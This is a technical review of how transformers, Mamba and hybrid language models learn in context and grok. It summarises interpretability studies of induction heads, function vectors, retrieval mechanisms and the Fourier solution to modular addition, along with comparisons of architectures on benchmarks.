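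Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that speed and capacity can both matter. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from varying numbers of Markov chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorized them and never learned to estimate new ones. With more, it first learned a general method. It later switched to memorizing when there were up to about 7,000 chains, but apparently never did beyond that because it could not store them all reliably.

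They tested the explanation for the lower threshold by changing how fast the network learned the general method or memorized. Slowing only the general method during training, with the architecture unchanged, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by telling the network which chain it was reading, raised the threshold about tenfold. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a curve, because each intervention moved the threshold in the predicted direction.

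Both studies used transformers, and the exponentials in Nguyen and Reddy's equations come from softmax attention. The broader idea requires only that one part of a network uses the context and another memorizes. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs also switched from memorized tasks to a general method as the number of tasks grew. A race between two such parts would produce this switch, but limited capacity could too.

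In both the race model and the spectral theory of grokking, the slower solution grows only while some training error remains. In the race model, memorization can remove that error and permanently stop in-context learning. In the spectral theory, weight decay maintains some error, so the general solution keeps growing after the network has memorized its training set. If this comparison is right, stronger weight decay on the memorizing part should let in-context learning appear late in runs where it would otherwise never appear. Nguyen and Reddy's standard runs used almost no weight decay, so they do not test this prediction.

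## What is found inside trained networks

Networks with and without attention can learn in context and can grok. Researchers have looked inside trained networks and changed individual parts to find out whether both kinds use the same computations. Two networks can perform the same function, such as finding a key and returning its value, using different operations. Some disagreements in this literature arise because one team describes the function and another describes the operations that carry it out.

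### What an intervention can show

An attention layer usually runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own weights. The weakest evidence that a head matters is a correlation, such as an attention pattern that fits the task. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal values, also gives only correlational evidence, because it can show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

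Ablation disables part of a network. In mean ablation, the experimenter replaces an attention head's output with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever was specific to the current input. If accuracy falls, the head contributed to it, but the head may have contributed even if accuracy stays the same, because other heads can perform the same function. Patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. If this corrects a wrong answer, the copied value carried information that the failed run lacked.

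Both methods identify parts of a trained network that cause an answer, but they don't explain why training produced those parts. Ablating a transformer's attention heads also can't show that in-context learning needs attention, because a network trained without attention might have learned to do it another way.

### Induction heads

Suppose that a transformer has read A B C D A. If the earlier pattern repeats, the next token is B. Two heads in different layers can produce this prediction:

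1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The vector at B's position then contains both "this is B" and "A came before".
2. At the final A, the induction head's query matches keys that contain "A came before". Only B's position has such a key, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the final position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

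The first step is necessary because matching the final A directly would lead to the earlier A, not to the token after it. This is why Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it does not depend on memorized word pairs. The same heads also seem to continue looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones.

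Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same short period when the models gained most of their ability to benefit from context. When a change to the architecture made the heads form at a different time, the timing of the gain shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced the benefit from context.

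"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence that these heads drive in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models with MLPs. Lee and colleagues' attention-free story models show a jump in in-context learning similar to the one that occurs when induction heads form, which is a further reason for caution.

### Function vectors

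Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss over a text. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt measured both this and performance on few-shot tasks, in 12 transformers with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with heads that carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate.

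Suppose that the examples pair countries with their capitals and the last item is Peru. The method for finding function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, has three steps:

1. Run the model on many such prompts and average each head's output. The individual countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly reflects what the prompts share, which is the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
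3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the correct answer's score rises.

In symbols, the score of head a is

f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā the head's average output, y the correct answer and f the model. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the highest-scoring heads. Adding it while the model processed shuffled prompts restored most of the normal accuracy in most of the models. The vector specifies the task, but the rest of the network still has to supply the capital of Peru.

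Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. However, the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Ablating induction heads may therefore also remove heads that matter for another reason.

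Ablating either induction heads or function-vector heads, while sparing the top heads of the other type, helps separate their effects. In models above a billion weights, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In models above 345 million weights, the statistical measure instead depended more on induction heads, though the difference shrank with size. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they largely explain different senses of in-context learning.

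The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the experimenters chose them by their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads by their attention patterns on random tokens. Using separate tasks for choosing and testing heads kept the result from being circular, but did not remove this advantage. The term "function-vector head" also describes what a head's output does, not how the head computes it.

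Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help models learn function vectors. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them later, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Removing induction heads during training would test their suggestion, but they only ablated heads in trained models.

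### Two circuits in one architecture

Gibson and colleagues found that the same architecture can develop either of two mechanisms. They traced the connections in their two-layer transformers by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed.

When the training data contained many Markov chains, the transformer formed an induction head. The first attention layer attended to the previous state, and the second collected the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. With few chains, the first layer did much the same, but the second spread its attention over the whole sequence. This produced a vector that identified the chain, which later parts of the network used to retrieve memorized transition probabilities.

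That vector resembles a function vector, since it specifies which of several known tasks applies. All the networks had attention, but the number of chains and the length of training determined which mechanism each one used.

### Function vectors in Mamba and hybrid models

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including transformers, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2 and two hybrids. They treated the parallel parts of a state-space layer as heads. They tested the top heads by mean ablation and by steering, which adds the heads' average outputs to a prompt without examples.

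On tasks that rely on stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, steering improved accuracy in the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids, but hardly changed it in Mamba-2. Yet ablating Mamba-2's top heads reduced accuracy about as much as in the other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that these heads matter for another reason, and suspect that Mamba-2 learns in context by a different mechanism.

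Head size is another possible explanation. Mamba has no separate heads, so Wang and colleagues treated each layer as one head, and steering a head changed the whole layer's output. Mamba-2 splits each layer into many small heads, and the team thinks each may be too small to represent a task. If so, Mamba-2 might use function vectors spread over many heads, and scoring heads one at a time could miss them.

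In the hybrids, steering the attention heads helped much more than steering the Mamba heads. This is especially informative for Zamba2, because fewer than 8% of its heads are attention heads (192, compared with 2,368 Mamba-2 heads), yet they include most of the important ones. It is less surprising that most of the important heads in Hymba, the other hybrid, are attention heads, because they make up 25 of the 26 heads in each layer. Steering both kinds in Hymba worked better than steering attention alone.

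Function vectors explained less about tasks that depend on understanding a passage, such as classifying its sentiment. Steering had weak and erratic effects on these tasks, even in transformers, and it reduced the accuracy of one transformer, Qwen2.5. Yet every model could learn from examples with consistently swapped labels, so some other mechanism must contribute. The models were also trained on different data, so architecture may not explain all the differences between them.

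### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Many prompts require a model to find one item in the prompt rather than identify the task, as few-shot prompts do. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied how models find an item using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model must answer with a letter, so it has to both select the right option and find that option's letter in the prompt.

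One mechanism reported in trained networks answers multiple-choice questions in two stages. A gather head condenses each option, such as "B. Access Point", into the vector at the option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head combines these vectors at the end of the prompt and gives the most weight to the right one. State-space models also weight earlier positions, so one can compare their patterns with attention's.

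Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, in Falcon-Mamba-7B, and in Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2. They removed the later layers of each model and most heads in the last two remaining layers, then restricted the gather heads to tokens within one answer option and the aggregate heads to the options' last tokens. The models kept their MMLU accuracy, so gathering and aggregating are sufficient for this task.

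Other interventions tested how much each model depends on such heads. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Intervention | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | disable either of two heads | 66% | 24% to 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, complete | disable 10 heads | 68% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, complete | disable 20 heads | 68% | 38% |
| Llamba-8B | disable 30 heads | 61% | 58% |
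| Zamba2-7B, hybrid | disable 9 attention heads | 64% | 35% |

The first row shows the largest effect, but that model had also lost its last 14 layers and all the other heads in its last two remaining layers, so no other head could take over. The complete transformer lost much less accuracy when ten heads were removed. Its scores on tests of knowledge barely changed, which suggests that these heads mainly help the model find information in the prompt.

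Llamba barely changed because it divides the task among many weaker heads. Its weighting patterns are smoother than attention's, so it mixes in irrelevant tokens. Bick and colleagues confirmed this weakness in another version of Llamba, whose layers they had trained separately to imitate Llama's. This version's MMLU score rose from 33% to 44% when they replaced one head with the corresponding attention head from Llama, and to 50% when they replaced two.

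Llama, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba are weaker evidence that transformers and state-space models developed the gather-and-aggregate mechanism independently than three independently trained models would be. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama and has its gather and aggregate heads in the same two layers as Llama, so it may have inherited the arrangement. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it was not trained to imitate a transformer.

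### Where a key meets its value

Small models trained on associative recall suggest a larger difference. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, traced how a model that reads A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C produces the answer, 3. They replaced the first C with another key, which made the model fail, and then restored the original internal vector at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring the vector at the 3 repairs the answer, that position already contained the link between C and 3, as in an induction head.

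The table gives the probability of the correct answer in the largest models tested, with 32 pairs in the prompt. Based is a model that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

| Model | Original | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
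| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

Attention and Based link each value to its key in the first layer and use that link in the second. Mamba and DeltaNet move the answer to the final key by the end of the first layer, and their accuracy is not much lower.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues conclude that Mamba also performs a form of induction, but within one layer. Its short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, carries information about the key forward, and its memory then does the retrieval. Mamba did not learn the task without the convolution, but a convolution over two tokens was enough.

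In a harder task, where keys and values were not always next to each other, Mamba again used its convolution. When the researchers removed the convolution, Mamba instead learned a two-layer mechanism like that of attention.

Bick and colleagues argue that the two studies disagree because one used shallow models on artificial tasks and the other used pretrained language models. The comparison also depends on the level of description. Broadly, both families combine pieces of information that belong together and then retrieve the combination. In detail, they differ in which operation performs each step, how sharply it selects, and which layer it occurs in.

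### Choosing what to store before it is needed

A recurrent model has to decide what to store as it reads. In Mamba-2, this depends on a gate Δ, which the model computes from the current token:

hₜ = e^(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

A large Δ writes the new token strongly and erases much of the old memory, while a small one leaves the memory almost unchanged.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (*Beyond State Capacity*, 2026) studied these gates in two pretrained Mamba-2 models with about 7 and 8 billion weights. The prompt gave a name, then a phone book, and the model had to return that person's number. Accuracy fell as the phone book got longer, even though the name came first and the model only needed to store one number. Memory size should therefore not have been the problem. In the Kempner Institute's similar test, small recurrent models trained for the task had handled long texts perfectly, so the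 weakness may come from what models learn from ordinary language training.

Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues then ran the unmarked prompt with gate values copied from the marked one, only for the roughly ten tokens of the phone number, and accuracy rose almost to the marked prompt's level. Copying gate values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unmarked level. Enlarging these gate values made retrieval nearly perfect, and shrinking them made it fail.

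These interventions show that the gates control whether the number gets stored. The explanation of why the gates are wrong relies more on probes. Without the marker, a token's vector takes nearly ten layers to clearly show that the token belongs to the requested entry, and the gates reflect this several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number have already processed it. Attention avoids this particular difficulty because it keeps every token available.

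### The Fourier solution to modular addition

Researchers have looked inside networks that grok for the general solution that replaces memorization. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out one such solution in transformers trained on modular addition. The network represents numbers by sine and cosine waves and adds them with trigonometric identities, according to Swaroop's summary in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026).

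For a modulus p and a frequency k, let θ = 2πk/p. The embedding of a contains cos(θa) and sin(θa), which place the number on a circle. Two identities combine a and b:

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb)
sin(θ(a + b)) = sin(θa)cos(θb) + cos(θa)sin(θb)

The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(θ(a + b − c)) = cos(θ(a + b))cos(θc) + sin(θ(a + b))sin(θc)

which is highest when c equals a + b modulo p.

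On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network starts with 270 and 150 degrees:

| Number | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| 9 + 5, by the identities | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The last row is the point at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and the opposite hour, 8, gets −1. The remainder needs no separate step, because numbers that differ by 12 fall at the same point on the circle.

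With p = 97, the frequency k = 1 alone barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from an answer that is off by one, which scores 0.998. Adding the scores for k = 30 raises the correct answer to 2 and lowers the neighbour to 0.63. An answer off by three still scores 1.88, so a network benefits from using more frequencies.

### The same solution in MLPs

The identities require products such as cos(θa)cos(θb). Attention can supply products because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Gromov's MLP gets them by squaring a sum, and Gromov also wrote down weights that do this without any training. Hidden unit i has a frequency and two phases, and its inputs from a and b are

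A = θa − φ_a and B = θb − φ_b

after taking the cosine of each. If the unit squares their sum, the result contains

2 cos(A) cos(B) = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The first term on the right contains the sum a + b. The unit's output weight for answer c is cos(θc − φ_a − φ_b). Multiplying that weight by the first term gives a part proportional to cos(θ(a + b − c)), as in the Fourier solution. The other parts depend on the phases, which differ between units, so they largely cancel when the network adds up enough units. Swaroop's implementation of these weights reached 99.97% accuracy with 128 squaring units.

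Swaroop also trained MLPs that used ReLU and found a different weight structure. The input weights were close to square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value instead of rising and falling smoothly. Gromov's relation between the phases still held almost exactly:

φ_out = φ_a + φ_b

MLPs share a periodic solution, but its detailed form depends on the non-linear function. In constructed ReLU networks with 128 hidden units, square-wave input weights gave 79.7% accuracy and cosine weights gave 74.8%. With squaring units, the cosine weights were better. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine also arrived at a Fourier solution, so periodic features are not specific to neural networks.

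### Whether the solution exists before grokking

Swaroop argues that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already contains. To test this, Swaroop measured the main frequency and the phases of each hidden unit, discarded the learned weights, and built a new network from ideal waves with those frequencies and phases. The rebuilt networks in this table have square-wave input weights and cosine output weights, and the figures are averages over 15 runs:

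| Trained network | Its own test accuracy | Accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, just after fitting the training set | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Rebuilding from random weights gave about 1%, so the procedure does not create the solution on its own. By the time the network had fitted its training set, its weights contained much of the information needed for the general solution. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the lazy-to-rich theory, in which useful features appear only after the network fits the training set.

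However, the original network got almost every test pair wrong, so it could not use this information. Rebuilding supplies clean waves, equal strengths for all units and no constant terms, all chosen with knowledge of the solution. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and constants, accuracy just after memorization was only 37% to 63%. The evidence better supports the claim that the ingredients come before grokking than the claim that the working algorithm does. The result also comes from networks with one hidden layer on a single task, and rebuilding failed for networks that used tanh.

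### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) reports that transformers with learned attention and those with uniform attention solve modular addition differently, as expected if attention affects the general solution. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with each type of attention and with mixtures of the two, and described two algorithms.

The clock algorithm is the Fourier solution above, in which the attention layer adds the angles of a and b. The pizza algorithm adds their vectors instead:

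(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb)

Adding the unit vectors at angles θa and θb gives a unit vector at angle θ(a + b)/2, multiplied by 2cos(θ(a − b)/2). The direction depends on the sum of the two numbers, but the length depends on their difference, so the points fill a disc instead of lying on a circle. On the 12-hour clock, the vectors for 3 and 9 cancel, and all information about their sum is lost at that frequency. Uniform attention is enough to add the vectors, and the MLP then has to turn the result into an answer.

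Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. Their argument starts from an earlier finding that, before the non-linear function, units in the first MLP layer approximately compute

cos(θa + φ_L) + cos(θb + φ_R)

A proof shows that if the two phases are always equal, units with the same frequency together represent the pizza disc. If the phases are independent, the units represent a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. A clock cannot arise under these assumptions.

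The proof does not establish whether trained networks meet its assumptions, so the team examined hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59. Transformers with learned attention, transformers with uniform attention, and an MLP that added the two embeddings at the start all had nearly equal phases and formed discs. A model that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a clock also formed a disc. An MLP that received the embeddings side by side instead formed a torus.

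Learned and uniform attention were about 0.02 apart on a measure of how differently two architectures distribute their phases. The MLP that added its inputs was about 0.10 from uniform attention and 0.12 from learned attention. These differences are small but statistically significant, so the phase distributions are nearly, but not exactly, the same.

This is good evidence against a clock in the first MLP layer, where Zhong and colleagues' account predicts one. It is weaker evidence that the whole computation is identical, because networks can represent the inputs the same way and then process them differently. The two kinds of transformer were also trained with different learning rates and weight decays. All the networks trained on 90% of the addition table, which would normally leave little or no grokking delay, so the comparison covers the solutions they reach but not how long they take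 to reach them.

In these experiments, the clearest difference was between two MLPs without attention. The representation was a disc when the embeddings were added and a torus when they were kept separate. The way a network combined its inputs therefore affected the representation more than whether its attention was learned or uniform.

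## Measurements on large pretrained language models

Pretrained Mamba models, which have no attention, learn to use examples in their input even when they train only on ordinary text. The experiments with small networks had left this open. Mamba models are worse than transformers at finding exact items in a long input, as the small-scale results suggested, but adding a few attention layers removes most of this weakness. There is much less evidence on grokking in language models, and all of it comes from models with attention.

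### Few-shot tasks in pretrained Mamba

In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion weights on 27 short tasks, such as translating a word, forming a plural or picking an item from a list. Each prompt contained five solved examples. The largest Mamba did about as well as GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion weights, and came close to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. A model without attention can therefore acquire few-shot learning from training on ordinary text.

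Mamba also outperformed RWKV at similar sizes, although neither has softmax attention and both were trained on the same public text dataset, the Pile. Some differences between architectures must therefore have causes other than attention.

The comparison with transformers is imprecise because the models differed in size, and some also differed in training data. The prompts were also too short to reveal a problem with retrieval, since a fixed-size memory can easily hold five brief examples.

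### Mamba and a transformer trained on the same text

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) made a much closer comparison. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same training settings. On five standard tests of common sense and language understanding, given without examples, all three averaged about 68%.

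The models differed clearly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With five solved examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46%, Mamba 28% and Mamba-2 29%, where guessing scores 25%. When Waleffe and colleagues left the lettered options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the answers, Mamba and the transformer both scored 39%. The Mamba models had the knowledge but had trouble connecting the right answer to its letter. Bick and colleagues later found gather and aggregate heads for that step.

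Waleffe and colleagues also trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the gap almost closed, with the transformer scoring 50% and Mamba-2 49%. Without examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 was slightly ahead. The five examples still helped the transformer more, adding 4.4 points to its score and 1.5 to Mamba-2's. The longer runs also used larger batches and a higher learning rate, so the extra text may not be the only reason Mamba-2 improved.

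More training helped much less with looking up a number in a phone book. The transformer was nearly perfect with phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, both Mamba models began to fail at about 500 tokens, and even after 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 could not handle phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens. The wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, so the models had kept an imprecise version of the entry.

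Mamba-2 did poorly at retrieval mainly when the text contained similar items. On three tests with a single item hidden in a text of 4,000 tokens, it scored 100%, 98% and 83%, about as well as the transformer. On three tests with similar items as distractors, it scored 40%, 14% and 6%, while the transformer scored 100%, 94% and 58%.

### What four attention layers restored

Waleffe and colleagues then trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 MLP layers and only four attention layers. They chose this proportion of attention layers after experiments with much smaller models, where the loss was lowest at about 8%. The table compares the three models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. RULER is a set of 13 artificial tests of finding, tracking and combining information in a long input.

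| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard tests, average | 68.1 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| MMLU, no examples | 45.7 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| MMLU, five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| Nine long-document tasks, average | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

The hybrid also looked up phone numbers perfectly in inputs of up to 5,500 tokens, longer than any it had seen in training. After further training on inputs of 128,000 tokens, it could do the same in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. A model evidently does not need attention in most of its layers to retrieve exact items.

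When Waleffe and colleagues extended both models to 16,000 tokens, the hybrid's lead on RULER grew to 12 points. Attention and recurrence may not explain all of that lead, because the transformer used a rotary position encoding and the hybrid used none. Lee and colleagues found that the position encoding alone can determine whether a small transformer works on long prompts.

On real documents, the 16,000-token transformer scored slightly higher than the hybrid, 45.2 to 44.6. Its advantage was mainly on questions that draw on several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, where it scored 48.6 and the hybrid scored 42.2. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the hybrid's Mamba-2 layers, which receive the question only at the end. The hybrid also seemed more sensitive to the wording of prompts. On one set of questions, small changes to the prompt moved its score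 between 10.6 and 16.2, and the transformer's between 15.3 and 17.7.

### Whether Mamba's memory is too small

The proved lower bound on memory is much too low to explain Mamba's retrieval failures at these lengths, which are usually attributed to its fixed memory filling up. The 8-billion-weight Mamba-2 has 56 layers with 128 heads each, and every head stores 64 × 128 numbers, for a total of about 59 million. The digits in a phone book with 150 entries take about 5,000 bits, so the model has thousands of times more memory than it needs to store them, although no trained network uses its memory perfectly.

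Yarden and colleagues studied this same model and Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code. Their phone-book experiments are also evidence against memory size being the only cause. To test whether the failure occurs when the model stores the entry or when it answers, they replaced the phone numbers with professions and trained probes to read the right profession from the model's memory after the model had read past it. The probes did worse on ordinary prompts than on prompts that marked the right entry, so much of the information was already missing before the model began to answer.

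Yarden and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Mamba-2's gates respond too late to store the right entry. Ordinary training may reward using nearby text more than using a distant instruction, or the design may cause the delay, because each gate depends only on the current token's vector. The Kempner Institute's results with small recurrent models favour the first explanation. However, nobody has trained the large models directly on such a task, and Yarden and colleagues tested only Mamba-2, on one artificial task.

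### Mamba-3 and current hybrids

Mamba-3, a newer version of Mamba, can combine the previous input with the current one in each update and can rotate the contents of its memory as well as shrink them. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with other architectures in *Mamba-3*, using models with 1.5 billion weights, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard version of Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on ordinary language tests, and the transformer averaged 55.4%.

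Mamba-3 improved retrieval only in part. On a test of finding one item hidden in 2,048 tokens, it scored 95%, while Mamba-2 scored 54%. But on SWDE and FDA, two tests of extracting facts from loosely structured documents, Mamba-3 scored 28.5% and 23.4%, while the transformer scored 48.9% and 58.4%. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5% and 65.9%, better than the transformer on both. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use layers like theirs mostly in hybrids.

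Large developers have already moved in this direction. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes several of their models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has one full attention layer after every three recurrent ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear follows the same 3:1 pattern, according to *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (2026). The shares are easier to compare without the MLP layers:

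| Hybrid | Full attention among layers that mix positions |
|---|---|
| Waleffe and colleagues' model | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Lahoti and colleagues' hybrids | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion weights | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Kimi Linear | 1 in 4 (25%) |

Developers had trained hybrids on up to 36 trillion tokens by 2026, but controlled comparisons with transformers were still lacking at large scale, according to Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They therefore trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights to compare with Olmo 3, an existing transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates its memory matrix S by

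Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

where k is a key of length 1, v is its value, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. With β = 1/2, the bracket removes whatever the memory held under the key k, and the last term stores the new value there. Mamba-2, by contrast, can only fade everything in a head's memory at the same rate.

The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. It also did better on RULER when the inputs were long:

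| Input length in tokens | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid, same position method | Olmo Hybrid, other position method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the gain is 6 points when both models handle positions the same way. The later stages of training also differed somewhat in data and batch size, so the token savings in the main training run are the cleaner result.

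This comparison provides little evidence on whether a model needs full attention, because both models have the same share of full-attention layers. In Olmo 3, the other three quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces only those layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. The result suggests that full attention works better combined with recurrent layers than with sliding-window layers. A Gated DeltaNet layer also needs about a fifteenth of the memory of a sliding-window layer.

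### Delayed generalization in pretraining

The standard test for grokking does not apply to language-model training. A model usually sees most of its text only once, so it never fits a small training set perfectly over many passes, and there is no held-out part of the same task to test it on.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a transformer with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and science. Different texts reached a low loss at different times, and accuracy on related test questions rose later. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking, because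 there was no single moment at which the whole model began to generalize.

The delay is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on a text before being trained on it. This is already a kind of generalization. The sudden rises in accuracy are also partly due to how the test questions were grouped, because each group contained only questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint.

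OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many alternative MLPs, called experts. Li and colleagues found that after memorization, different texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts, and that this similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy (absolute correlations above 0.92). But each correlation used at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly.

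Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the improvement came from pretraining. They trained transformers with 35 to 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested, without fine-tuning, whether the model gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "Paula references Robert", than to an ungrammatical one, such as "Paula reference Robert".

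They split the sentence pairs by whether the critical phrase, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference", occurred word for word in the training text. In the main model, which has 60 million weights, accuracy typically reached 80% 300 to 600 steps later on phrases that did not occur than on those that did. The lag appeared for five of the six kinds of grammar they tested. Random splits of the same size rarely produced such a long lag.

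The random splits do not rule out every other explanation. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns earlier anyway. In addition, a phrase counted as seen if it occurred at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if that was after the model had learned to judge it correctly.

Even if exposure does cause the lag, the lag differs from grokking on modular arithmetic because Muckatira and colleagues' models were still improving on their training text. Performance on unfamiliar phrases also followed fairly soon. Any model that learns gradually might do better on familiar phrases first. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking, which seems right.

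*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that no study has shown that the numerical results of grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining. Pretraining differs from those experiments in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data. Verma's critical weight decays, for example, are not a guide to training a language model.

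### Whether a grokked circuit works for new facts

If grokking gives a model a general method, the method should also work for facts the model learns afterwards. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two-step questions. A model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but still fail to say directly when Barack's wife was born.

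They trained a transformer that reuses the same weights in several layers on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included every fact, but two-step questions about only 95% of them. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps, but needed about a million to reliably answer two-step questions about the remaining 5%. By then, the linking item (Michelle, in the example) could be read from its middle layers. He, Zhang and colleagues call this route through the linking item a generalization circuit.

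The model did not need such long training when the data was more varied. With added two-step questions that used the remaining facts in both positions, it developed the same circuit within 300,000 steps.

They then fine-tuned the grokked model on 2,000 new facts. With its existing circuit, the model could often answer at once if a question used a new fact in its first step. If the new fact came in the second step, the model still found the linking item but could not complete the answer without another long period of training or many more examples.

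In another version, the added training questions used the remaining facts only in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, but the linking item did not appear in the middle layers, and the model could not combine new facts with old ones. A grokking-like accuracy curve therefore does not show that the model has learned a general method.

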